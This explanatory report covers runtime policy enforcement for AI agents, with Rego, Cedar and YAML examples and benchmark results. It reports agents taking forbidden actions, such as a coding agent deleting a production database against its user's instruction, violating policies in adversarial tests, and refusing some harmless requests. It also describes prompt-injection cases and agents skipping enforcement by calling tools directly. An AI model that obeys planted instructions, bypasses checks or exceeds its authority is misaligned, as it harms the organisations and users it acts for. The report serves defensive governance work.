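# Adapting and reconciling the rules that govern AI agents: changing policies at runtime and negotiating conflicts automatically

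## How an AI agent's actions are checked against rules

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are requests to other software to query a database, send an email, run a program or make a payment. Organisations that run agents write policies for them, which are sets of rules for what an agent may, must or must not do. Under policy-as-code, people write these rules in a formal language, keep them under version control and test them like any other program. Software then checks each action against the rules before the action takes effect.

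Many of the methods for checking an agent's actions come from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. Access control was developed for programs whose behaviour their developers had fixed in advance. Agents are less predictable, and the circumstances they work in change. An agent that works across several departments or organisations also falls under several sets of rules, which may contradict each other.

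### The path of a tool call

A language model produces only text, so it cannot reach a database or a mailbox by itself. The program around the model gives it a list of tools with descriptions. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request that names it and fills in its arguments, such as a recipient and a message for an email tool. The program executes the request and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the resulting sequence of steps an execution path. A customer service agent's path might consist of fetching a support ticket, looking up the customer's account, drafting a reply and sending it.

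The system checks an agent's request against the rules before executing it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) organizes its review of the field around this step, because this is where a plan turns into an outside effect and software can still stop it. An enforcement point intercepts the request and sends it to a policy engine (security engineers usually call this a "policy decision point"). The policy engine finds the rules that apply, evaluates the request against them and returns a decision, which the enforcement point carries out. Conventional access control already divides the work this way and stores the rules separately, so that an administrator can update a policy without changing the application. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) recommends the same design for agents.

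*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called AgenticRei. An extractor reduces the intercepted request to a subject, an action and a resource, and discards any credential whose issuer the policy does not trust. The prototype only simulates the cryptographic part of that check. The engine matches the three items against its rules and returns a verdict and any duties attached to it. The enforcement point then either runs the call or tells the agent that the call violates policy. The language model plays no part in the verdict. If the engine crashes, times out or finds no matching rule, the call is denied. In preliminary measurements on one machine, the whole check took less than 10 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time a language model usually needs to produce its next step.

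The system can allow a request, deny it, or hold it and ask a person. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents all three outcomes for its coding agent, Claude Code. An allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule makes the program prompt the user each time, and a deny rule blocks the tool. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, so a request that matches both a deny rule and an allow rule does not run. Developers can also add their own checks, called hooks, which run before these rules. According to Anthropic, a hook can deny a call, but if it allows the call, the deny and ask rules still apply.

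Someone has to decide beforehand which actions a person must review. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, leaves that decision to designers and operators, never to the agent. It also recommends that agents stop and escalate by default when a situation is uncertain. However, Kaptein and colleagues expect a large fleet of agents to generate more requests than people can review carefully. Surapani and colleagues add that asking reviewers only whether to allow an action gives them too little information. They would show the operation, its arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the proposal.

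Surapani and colleagues count at least six places where rules can be enforced, from a guard beside the model to a check inside the service that handles the request. A guard near the model has access to the task and the conversation, but a tool call that takes another route can bypass it. A check at the service is much harder to bypass, but it often receives only a valid credential, with no information about the task or the person behind it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

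### Kinds of rule

Joshi and colleagues take their vocabulary from deontic logic, the formal study of what is permitted, forbidden and required. A *permission* lets an agent do something, as in "any agent may read a public document". A *prohibition* forbids an action, as in "no agent may delete a user record". An *obligation* requires an agent to do something, often as a consequence of an action the rule has just allowed. For example, an agent that installs software on a company's machine must notify the head of information security.

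A *dispensation* releases an agent from an obligation in stated circumstances. For example, US banking law requires a report on large cash transactions within 15 days, so a payments agent that handles one must file a report. A dispensation lifts that duty when the customer is in a class the law exempts. Under *default-deny*, the engine refuses any action for which it finds no permission. If the only rules in force were the two about public documents and user records, the engine would refuse an agent's attempt to edit a public document.

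Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions because an enforcement point can block an action but cannot make an agent perform one later. AgenticRei registers each obligation with a deadline before it returns the result of the permitted action, and it raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that compliance still depends on the agent's behaviour. Policy languages and engines also differ in how many of these kinds of rule they can express.

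### Instructions in a prompt and enforced rules

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database although its user had clearly told it to change nothing. If the agent's credentials had not allowed deletion, it could not have deleted the database even if it ignored the instruction.

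Several groups have measured how well written instructions stop agents from breaking rules. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes where a request steers it towards a tool call that breaks a policy. The agent made a violating call in more than 98% of these episodes without the policy in its prompt, and in 13% to 15% with it. It also refused about 9% of harmless requests. The 98% figure doesn't show how often the agent would break the policy in ordinary work, because all of those episodes were designed to cause a violation.

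Other experiments found a weaker and less consistent effect. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports violations in 286 of 300 risky cases without rules in the prompt and in 122 of 300 with them. With the rules included, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke them in 15 of its 60 cases, and the small model GPT-5.4 nano did so in 51 of 60. The prompt contained the organisation's general rules but left out facts about particular people and files needed to apply them, so part of the failure comes from missing information.

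*SOCpilot* (2026) tested agents on 200 security incidents. The same policy text lowered GPT-5.2's violation rate by a barely detectable margin and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's considerably. The effects were about 0.14 and 1.12 respectively on Cohen's *h*, which measures the gap between two proportions; 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.8 as large. All the violations involved actions that required approval. Software that removed the offending actions reduced the risk without reducing how much of their task the agents covered. Models stronger than the ones in these two tests now exist and may well follow instructions better.

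Even with a better model, however, an instruction does not make an action impossible. Kaptein and colleagues describe a prompt as shifting the probabilities of the paths an agent may take without removing any of them. The model also reads instructions and outside material as one body of text, so an attacker can plant a contrary instruction in an email or a web page, which is called prompt injection. An enforced rule holds even if the attack succeeds, because the enforcement point refuses the forbidden action when the agent attempts it. Prompts are still useful for reducing the number of bad actions an agent proposes, and Baracaldo does not object to using them for that.

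Enforcement requires every action to pass through the enforcement point. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent able to write and run code might call a tool directly and skip the check. Software must also be able to decide whether an action breaks the rule, as it can with a limit on the size of a transfer. It cannot do this for a rule against flattering the user, and Baracaldo accepts probabilistic methods as the best available for such rules.

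Policies that exist only as ordinary prose fall between these cases. Shang and colleagues trained a separate model, a guard, to read such a policy and judge each proposed call. It let a violation through in about 8% of the hostile episodes and wrongly blocked a call in 6% to 7% of the harmless ones. Such a guard can block with certainty any action it judges to be a violation, but that judgment is still a model's prediction.

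### Why fixed rules strain under agents

A fixed list of permissions suits a program that does the same thing every time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that an agent given the same prompt twice may act differently because of randomness in the model or differences in its context or surroundings. Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. Testers therefore cannot examine everything an agent might do before release and write rules to fit it.

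An agent also chooses its tools while it runs, and the number of available tools keeps growing. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any change to its code. If a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends checking permissions again for each request. A list of approved tools is not enough either. In the tests by Shang and colleagues, every violation used a tool that the policy allowed, such as a transfer tool with an amount above the limit.

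Sometimes no single step is at fault. Reading a database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but an agent that reads confidential records and then emails someone outside the organisation may have leaked them. To capture this, Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s\**, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent, *P* its path so far, *s\** the action it proposes and Σ a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is the probability that the action violates the policy, and for most practical rules it is simply 0 or 1. Ordinary access control uses only *A* and the type of *s\**. A rule that a high-risk agent may send nothing outside until a person has approved it needs *P* as well, because the engine must look for the approval among the earlier steps. The engine need not reread the whole path each time. It can keep a few running values,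 such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched and whether an approval has occurred. The framework is a conceptual proposal, and its authors report no experiments.

Σ is needed because agents can delegate tasks to each other. Suppose a bank has an information barrier between its advisers and its traders, and each side has an agent. The advisory agent reads data on a pending deal and then hands a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they may have carried information across the barrier.

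Limits on a task can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays, because nothing at that step shows what the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act, had authorised.

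### Changing rules and conflicting rules

This creates two problems that need different remedies. The first is how to change the rules as circumstances change. An agent's authority, the range of actions it is currently allowed to take, may be too wide after a suspicious tool call and too narrow after months of reliable work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to widen access in phases, roll it back after failures and use software that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This problem arises even when a single organisation writes every rule. Solving it requires evidence about the agent and its situation, including some estimate of risk, and a decision about who may tighten or loosen a policy.

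The other problem is how to reconcile rules that conflict, which can happen even when nothing changes. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent with one policy that bars it from sending emails and another that requires it to message an emergency contact when a user is in danger of self-harm. Someone has to rank the two rules, or the parties behind them have to agree on terms, because more information about the agent does not resolve the conflict. Baracaldo lists resolving such conflicts among the field's open issues.

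The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a hospital's research agent proposes to send a study dataset to a partner university. The hospital forbids exporting patient records without the privacy officer's approval, but the study's own rules permit export to the partner. The hospital also requires identifiable records to be deleted within 6 months of export, while the university requires study data to be kept for at least 12 months.

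## Languages and engines for writing agent rules as code

The hospital's ban on exporting patient records is a sentence in a policy document. Before software can enforce it, someone has to rewrite it in a language that a policy engine can evaluate. Languages such as Rego, Cedar and XACML come from conventional access control. Several groups have since designed formats specifically for agents, some of which use Rego or Cedar underneath.

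No common standard has emerged. Joshi and colleagues report that design patterns from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommend Rego's engine and Cedar, but consider both too limited for agents. In *Machine-readable governance*, the non-profit Open Data Institute (ODI) announces a review of the field that was just starting in September 2026. Among other things, the institute wants to find out whether existing vocabularies can express purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use data only for the purpose for which it collected them.

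### The hospital's rule in Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine whose rules are written in a language called Rego. A program sends OPA a request in JSON, a common text format for structured data. OPA evaluates the request using the rules and any reference data it has loaded, then returns a result, also in JSON. Whoever writes the policy decides whether that result is a yes or no, a list of reasons or a longer record.

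The hospital's ban could look like this:

```rego
package hospital.export

deny contains "Patient records need the privacy officer's approval" if {
    input.action == "export"
    input.dataset.class == "patient_record"
    not approved
}

approved if {
    some approval in input.approvals
    approval.role == "privacy_officer"
    approval.dataset == input.dataset.id
}
```

The `package` line names the policy, and the calling program uses that name to ask for its result. The next line creates a set called `deny` and adds the message to it if every line between the braces holds: the proposed action is an export, the dataset consists of patient records, and `approved` does not hold. The second rule makes `approved` hold if the request includes an approval from the privacy officer for this dataset. Without that rule's last line, an approval for one dataset would allow all of them to be exported.

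When the research agent proposes to send the study dataset and the list of approvals is empty, OPA returns a set containing one message, and the enforcement point refuses the export. Once the privacy officer has approved, OPA returns an empty set, which means only that the ban does not apply. Under default-deny, another rule must still permit the export.

The rule does not block an export if the request leaves out the dataset's class. The comparison in the fifth line then has no value, so the rule does not fire and OPA returns an empty set. The author can prevent this by adding a rule that denies any export of a dataset whose class is unknown. A missing approval does lead to a denial, because `not approved` holds whenever OPA cannot establish an approval.

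The answer is also only as reliable as the information in the request. The list of approvals has to come from the hospital's own records, because an agent that could write to the list could approve its own export.

### Cedar and XACML

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, which is narrower than Rego. Every request names a principal, an action and a resource, and adds a context, such as the time or the recipient. (Cedar uses "principal" for whoever makes the request, which here is the agent itself.) The engine also receives data about how these things are grouped, for example which datasets belong to which study. It returns either allow or deny, along with the names of the policies that determined the answer and any errors. The study's permission to export to the partner could read:

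```cedar
permit (
    principal == Agent::"research-agent",
    action == Action::"export",
    resource in Study::"heart-study"
)
when { context.recipient == "partner-university" };
```

A prohibition has the same form but begins with `forbid`. If no policy permits a request, Cedar denies it. If evaluating a policy causes an error, for instance because the context contains no recipient, Cedar skips that policy. Skipping a permission is safe, but skipping a prohibition can allow an action it should have blocked, much as in the Rego example. Cedar's validator checks policies against a description of the expected data and can catch most such mistakes before the policies are used.

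XACML is the oldest of the three. OASIS, a standards body, ratified its first version in 2003 and version 3.0 in 2013. A request lists attributes of the subject, the resource, the action and the environment. A rule has a target that selects the requests it applies to, a condition, and an effect of either Permit or Deny. For the hospital's ban, the target would be exports of patient records, the condition would be that no approval exists, and the effect would be Deny. XACML uses XML for all this, which takes far more text than Rego or Cedar.

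An XACML engine can return four outcomes: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no rule covers the request, and Indeterminate when it cannot evaluate a rule. If a rule's author marks an attribute as required, the rule becomes Indeterminate when that attribute is missing. The enforcement point can therefore distinguish a request that no rule forbids from one that the engine could not check.

XACML also lets a decision carry obligations, which instruct the enforcement point to do things such as log the access or inform the patient, and advice, which the enforcement point may ignore. OASIS published a first committee draft of version 4.0 in February 2026. The draft merges obligations and advice into one element called a notice, with a flag for whether it is binding. It also removes the distinction between policies and sets of policies and gives targets and conditions the same structure. A companion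 format called JACAL expresses the same policies in JSON.

### Default actions and errors in Microsoft's toolkit

A general-purpose policy engine evaluates the requests it receives. Microsoft points out in its June 2026 announcement of a new policy layer for agents that such engines have no model of how an agent works. A developer still has to decide when to call the engine during a run, what information to collect first and how to apply the result.

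Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software released in April 2026, supplies those parts. It intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks them against policies. Microsoft (2026) divided it into seven packages that developers can install separately, and it connects to common frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, defines the toolkit's own rule format. Authors write the rules in YAML, a text format common in configuration files. This policy blocks a tool for exporting datasets and allows everything else:

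```yaml
rules:
  - name: block-export
    condition:
      field: tool_name
      operator: eq
      value: export_dataset
    action: deny
    priority: 100
defaults:
  action: allow
```

A condition compares one field of the request with one value, using one of nine operators, such as "equals", "greater than" or "contains". The action can allow the request, deny it, or allow it and log it for review. The engine tries the rules in order of priority and stops at the first that matches.

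Each rule holds a single condition, so the hospital's ban, which combines three tests, does not fit into one rule. An author could approximate it with a chain of rules, the first of which allows everything that isn't an export. But the engine stops at the first match, so those allowed actions would skip every rule below it. The surrounding program could instead work out the answer and pass it to the engine as one field, but part of the policy would then sit in ordinary program code. The remaining option is to write the ban in Rego or Cedar and connect that engine to the toolkit. The toolkit consults an external engine only when none of its own rules matches, so a broad "allow" rule in YAML would bypass the ban.

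If no rule matches, the toolkit applies the default action, which is to allow unless the author changes it. It also allows every action if no policy is loaded. A condition that refers to a missing field counts as not matching, so a denial rule can fail silently, as in Rego. The toolkit's framework adapters apply a separate set of limits that are similarly permissive. For example, an empty list of allowed tools permits every tool.

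The specification requires the engine to deny an action if it meets an unexpected error while evaluating the request. But if an external engine such as OPA returns an error, the toolkit skips it and tries the next one, and if they all return errors, it applies the default action. A hospital that wrote its export ban in Rego and kept the toolkit's defaults could therefore lose the ban whenever OPA failed.

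Another clause of the draft requires a denial when there is an error in communicating with an external engine. One way to reconcile the two clauses is to deny when the call to the engine crashes and use the default when the engine returns an error message. The same outage could then block an export or allow it, depending on how the connecting code reports the problem. Setting the default to "deny" removes the difference, but the organisation then has to write a permission for everything its agents need to do.

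The Agent Control Specification, the policy layer that Microsoft announced in June, avoids most of this. It replaces the single-condition format with rules written in Rego or Cedar. A separate file, the manifest, links each policy to one of eight points in an agent's run, such as before a model call, before a tool call, or before the final output. In Microsoft's example, an email agent may write only to internal addresses. The manifest attaches one Rego policy to the point before each tool call, and the same two files produce the same decision whether the agent runs in Python or Node.js.

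At each point the policy receives the item under review, such as the arguments of a tool call, and a snapshot of the wider situation, which can include earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data and the state of any approval. The input can also include the output of a classifier or another language model, such as a label marking a document as confidential. The engine always gives the same answer to the same input, but a rule that relies on such a label can give the wrong answer when the label is wrong.

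A policy can return one of five verdicts: allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it, send it to a person, or replace part of it, for example by blacking out a name. Under Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, any engine failure leads to a denial. The action also does not run if a policy asks for a person's approval and nobody is available to give it.

Microsoft's *agt-policies*, the package that connects existing agents to the new layer, converts an adapter's old limits into Rego without changing their meaning. For example, an empty list of allowed tools still permits every tool. The package was an early test version in June 2026.

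### A policy card for a payments agent

The formats above contain rules for an engine and little else. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposed a JSON document that also records who is responsible for the rules, what evidence to keep and which regulations they serve. A card belongs to one deployed agent in one setting. It has ten required sections:

- The card's name, version and owner
- The application, the people involved and the jurisdictions
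- The laws and internal policies that apply
- The rules for individual actions
- Obligations, such as recording a customer's consent
- What to log, for how long, and who reviews it
- Performance targets, and failures that trigger an immediate review
- How to change the card
- Links to standards and laws, such as the EU AI Act
- Related documents

Each rule for an action has an identifier, a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect. The effect is to allow the action, deny it or require escalation to a person, who must decide. Rules can also specify the evidence to record. A card may contain exceptions, but each one needs an approver, a justification and an expiry time.

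One of Mavračić's examples is a card for a retail bank's payments agent in Britain. The agent may make a payment on its own if the customer has passed the identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the amount is no more than £2,000, the payee is known, the customer's device is reasonably trusted, and there is no match with a sanctions list. A supervisor must approve the payment first if the score is 0.70 or higher, if the payee is new and the amount is £1,000 or more, or if there is a mismatch in location. The agent may not pay at all if the identity check has failed or there is a sanctions match.

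The three rules that Mavračić prints are a selection, and on their own they leave gaps. None of them covers a low-risk payment of £2,500 to a known payee, or one of £500 to a new payee. They also overlap, since a payment with a risk score of 0.30 and a location mismatch meets the conditions for both approval and escalation. The abridged schema has no field for a default action, so the software that enforces the card must supply one. Two banks using the same card could therefore handle the £2,500 payment differently.

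Mavračić provides a validator for the cards. It checks, for example, that an expiry date does not precede a start date and that the bank keeps its logs at least until the next review. It would also catch a misspelt effect or a missing section. These checks do not show that the rules cover every payment.

A card can run in a policy gateway outside the agent, but Mavračić also describes agents that read their own card and check themselves against it. A gateway compares the risk score with the 0.70 threshold. If the language model interprets the card instead, the threshold is an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow. Neither arrangement checks the risk score itself, whose quality depends on the bank's fraud model.

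### Duties and classes of data in AgenticRei

AgenticRei, the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, gives obligations and dispensations a place in the language itself. It builds on Rei, an earlier policy language, and expresses rules in OWL, a standard for describing categories and the relations between them. Its payments example combines four rules:

1. The payments agent may not make a high-value payment on its own.
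2. The agent may make the payment if it presents an approval from the treasury authority that the policy names. A separate precedence rule lets this permission override the prohibition.
3. Whoever uses that permission must file the 15-day report on large cash transactions.
4. A dispensation lifts that duty for exempt customers.

The duty arises because the engine has allowed the payment. The dispensation cancels the report but doesn't affect whether the payment may go ahead, so an exempt customer's high-value payment still needs treasury approval.

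Joshi and colleagues offer the example as a remedy for authority creep, in which teams relax an agent's limits step by step without anyone deciding to give it more power. They argue that raising the limit would now be a recorded change of policy. But the printed rules do not specify an amount. The component that prepares the request labels a payment as high-value before the engine evaluates it, so an engineer could raise the limit by changing the cut-off there, without touching any of the four rules. The remedy works only if the cut-off is under the same control as the policy.

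The example is also incomplete. Its only permission to pay requires treasury approval, so under default-deny the rules would block even a $20 payment without that approval. A bank would need at least one more permission for routine payments.

OWL also lets an author write a rule for a whole class of data. In another example from Joshi and colleagues, a rule forbids agents to read protected health information. A separate file states which kinds of record belong to that class, including treatment plans and genetic test results. When the system loads the rules, the reasoning engine RDFox works out all the class memberships, including indirect ones. If the hospital later adds a new kind of record to the class, the ban covers it without a change to the rule.

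### What Rego and Cedar can express

Joshi and colleagues argue that obligations and class hierarchies are structurally impossible to express in engines such as Rego and Cedar. For Rego this is too strong. A Rego policy can return any structured result, and that includes a list of duties:

```rego
duties contains {"action": "file_report", "within_days": 15} if {
    input.payment.cash
    input.payment.amount > 10000
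    not input.customer.exempt
}
```

The last condition implements the dispensation. If the request omits whether the customer is exempt, the duty still applies, which is the safe outcome. Microsoft's new layer already uses Rego similarly, since its policies return a verdict with a reason, supporting evidence and, if necessary, a corrected version of the action.

Rego nevertheless has no concept of a duty. OPA treats `duties` like any other name, so the program that receives the list must be written to recognise it, store the deadline and raise an alarm. AgenticRei also leaves deadlines to a component outside its rule engine, which could equally process a list from Rego. Rei adds a shared meaning for such terms, so software can search a Rei policy for every dispensation, whereas in Rego a dispensation may be a single condition in the middle of a rule.

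The argument is stronger against Cedar, which can only return allow or deny. An author can attach a note to a permission, such as "file a report", and the calling program can look up the notes on the policies that determined the answer, but the notes don't affect how Cedar evaluates a request. To express the dispensation, the author would have to write one permission for exempt customers and another, with the note, for everyone else. This works for one duty but soon becomes clumsy as more are added.

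Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that XACML has obligations, but object that these are instructions to the enforcement point and that nobody tracks them after the decision. Tracking matters for a report due in 15 days, but much less for a log entry that the enforcement point can write immediately.

The idea of returning duties with a decision is also spreading to newer proposals. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, who work at the software company SuperAgentX AI, define evaluation as

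Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ),

where *q* is the request, Π the set of policies, *d* the decision and Γ the duties that come with it. Their design borrows its request format from Cedar and adds the duties.

In Cedar, one policy can cover a whole class hierarchy, so Joshi and colleagues are mistaken that a policy author must name every type of record or maintain a separate list. The operator `in`, which the study's permission uses above, also follows indirect membership. If genetic test results belong to health records, and health records belong to protected health information, one `forbid` policy on the top group covers all three. The hospital has to represent these classes as groups, because Cedar's built-in types cannot inherit from each other, and supply the memberships to the engine.

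Rego takes slightly more work, because the policy writer has to store the hierarchy as data and call a built-in function that finds everything reachable from a given starting point. Neither language offers OWL's general reasoning, which can infer that a record belongs to a class from its other properties, or combine definitions from several medical vocabularies. Policy writers can code such inferences by hand in Rego, but its rules may not refer to themselves, which excludes some chains of reasoning. AgenticRei would save real work for a hospital that already maintains its vocabularies in OWL.

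Joshi and colleagues also warn that in Rego and Cedar, a type of record missing from the list goes unprotected until somebody notices. In AgenticRei, too, a prohibition on health information does not cover a new type of record until someone adds it to the class. In the meantime, protection comes from default-deny, which Cedar applies automatically and a Rego author can add in one line.

### Measurements and adoption

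In preliminary measurements, AgenticRei took under 10 milliseconds per decision to check for prohibitions, check for permissions and search for duties. The reasoning engine used less than a millisecond of that, and communication between the programs took the rest. Joshi and colleagues do not report how the time grows with the number of rules, or how agents perform real tasks under the system.

Microsoft reports that its toolkit takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per check. The toolkit runs each check without calling a separate service, so the two numbers do not show which engine is faster.

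There is less evidence on whether these designs prevent harm. maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, a blog post, repeats a result from the project's own documentation. In Microsoft's tests, agents with only a safety prompt broke the policy in 26.67% of cases, and agents behind the toolkit never did. An enforcement point blocks whatever its rules cover, so this result mainly shows that the rules covered the test cases. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment for companies choosing technology, cites outside testers who examined the code and published 15 ways around the checks, but considered the architecture sound.

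Mavračić's example cards pass their validator, which tests the form of a card and not the behaviour of an agent that uses it.

Adoption figures mostly measure interest rather than production use. Microsoft's *Unified installer and runtime policy enforcement for the Agent Governance Toolkit* reports more than 9,400 copies of the code and 1,278 distinct developers within 14 days. Rubinlake counted about 6,180 stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like, but could not cite a documented production deployment. The toolkit was still a public preview, and one person had written much of the code.

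The best evidence of actual use comes from partner statements on Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* page, though these companies have a stake in the project. IBM reports that it has built agents for clients through its work with the specification, and KPMG and the network security company Aviatrix took part in a private trial. None of them says how many agents or decisions were involved. Another partner, the security company Geordie, has added import and export of the specification's policies to its product, which already supported Cedar.

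Rubinlake expects the main drawback to be reliance on developers. Changing a rule in the toolkit means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result, so the compliance and legal staff who know what the rule should be depend on engineers to write it correctly.

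## Turning written policies into executable rules

Language models can now write the first draft of a rule from ordinary text, which makes compliance staff less dependent on engineers. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) can describe a rule for an agent in plain English, and the service converts it to the policy language Cedar. The service also compares the draft with the descriptions of the agent's tools and, according to AWS, looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

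A drafted rule can run without errors and still differ in meaning from the sentence it came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) requires a translation to have both *coverage* and *faithfulness*. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the policy document appears in the code, and faithfulness means that the document justifies every rule in the code.

### From a sentence to a candidate rule

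Translation starts by cutting the document into requirements that make sense on their own. Legal texts make this difficult because their clauses refer to each other. *AgentODRL* (Zhong, Huang and Du, 2025) gives an example from China's Data Security Law. Article 48 sets a fine for refusing to cooperate in violation of Article 35, but only Article 35 explains who must cooperate with whom. The system copies the content of Article 35 into Article 48, then splits the text and translates each part separately.

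The words of each requirement must then correspond to something software can observe or do. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) uses a simulated in-car voice assistant. One rule requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. The compiled version names the tool call that triggers the rule, the tool that reads the window positions, the threshold, and the tool that closes a window. If the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's 100%, and the rear ones 0% and 10%, the rule requires two calls, one for each front window.

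*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) cites earlier findings that models turning written policies into rules can make up entities and attributes without grounding in the organisation's own data.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reduces this risk by leaving the model little to write. The NOMOS compiler turns a written policy into rules that an enforcement point applies to an agent's tool calls. A person first lists conditions that software can evaluate, such as "the cabin is basic economy" or "the user has confirmed". For each clause of the policy, the model picks a condition from the list and names the tools it applies to. Ordinary code then determines whether the rule is a prohibition, which blocks a call while the condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks it until the condition holds. In an earlier version the model wrote this part too, and some rules were reversed, blocking the permitted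 case.

An airline's policy, for example, contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." NOMOS turns it into a rule that prohibits using the flight-update tool while the reservation's cabin is basic economy. Because a model's output varies, NOMOS runs the extraction five times and keeps a rule only if most of the runs produced it. Each rule includes the sentence it came from, so a reviewer can compare the two.

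### Rules that cannot work

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop, both from the public benchmark τ²-bench. None of the candidate rules referred to a tool that didn't exist, but many could not have worked in practice.

The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. The agent could therefore never have used any tool. NOMOS fixed the rule by exempting the two lookup tools.

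It found five kinds of defect:

| Defect | Response | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Remove that tool from the rule | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read data | Limit the rule to tools that change data | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | Remove that tool, and reject the rule if none is left | 8 | 1 |
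| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | Reject the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" and NOMOS cannot narrow it | Reject the rule | 11 | 2 |
| **Defective candidates** | | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

With these checks, NOMOS repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. The checks use no language model, only the candidate rule, the tool descriptions and two small tables that list the tools that can satisfy each condition and the arguments each condition reads.

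In the end, NOMOS enforced 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates, because the same rule could appear in all five runs. The majority vote removed only three more candidates for the airline and one for the shop.

Yu and colleagues also drew a new set of candidates and compiled it with the checks switched off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five shop rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the agent authenticated the customer, although the airline had no tool for doing so.

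The checks examine one rule at a time. Two rules that each block the tool the other one needs would both pass.

### Testing the rules on recorded runs

A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy. In a simulated phone company, the policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS produced a rule that forbids sending a payment request when the bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

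To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues test the rules on recordings of the agent working without them. The phone company's rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs where the agent completed its task. The software flags any rule that refuses at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful runs. AWS's service lets operators run a similar test on live traffic, using a mode that logs each decision without enforcing it.

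This test misses errors that affect fewer calls. The rule on basic economy also blocks cabin upgrades that keep the same flights, which the airline's policy allows. Yu and colleagues found four such false refusals in a sample of recorded calls. Their hand-written reference rules contain the same mistake, so comparing the two sets does not reveal it.

Enforcing the compiled rules still cut the share of data-changing calls that violated the reference rules, from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The agent, which ran on a small open model, also completed airline tasks more consistently over repeated attempts. Its success on shop tasks did not change significantly.

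Missing rules were a larger problem than wrong ones. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's. Of the 40 violations that remained at the shop, 21 concerned two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule.

### The cost of stopping every attack in Slack

Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. One part simulates a workspace in the messaging service Slack, with text planted to make the agent do things such as invite an outsider. The benchmark has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one.

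| Slack workspace | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 70.5% | 90.5% |
| Compiled rules before the repair | 14.3% (15 of 105) | 57.1% |
| Compiled rules after the repair | 0% (0 of 105) | 14.3% |

The last column shows benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

The difference between the last two rows comes from a single repair. One rule was meant to stop the agent from contacting anyone the user had not named, but its condition read only an argument called `recipient`. The tools for inviting a user and posting to a channel have no such argument, so the rule never blocked calls to them. A further check found the mismatch and replaced the condition with one that tests whether the user named the target of the call, whatever the argument is called. This stopped the remaining 15 attacks, but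 it also stopped three quarters of the work the agent could still do before the repair.

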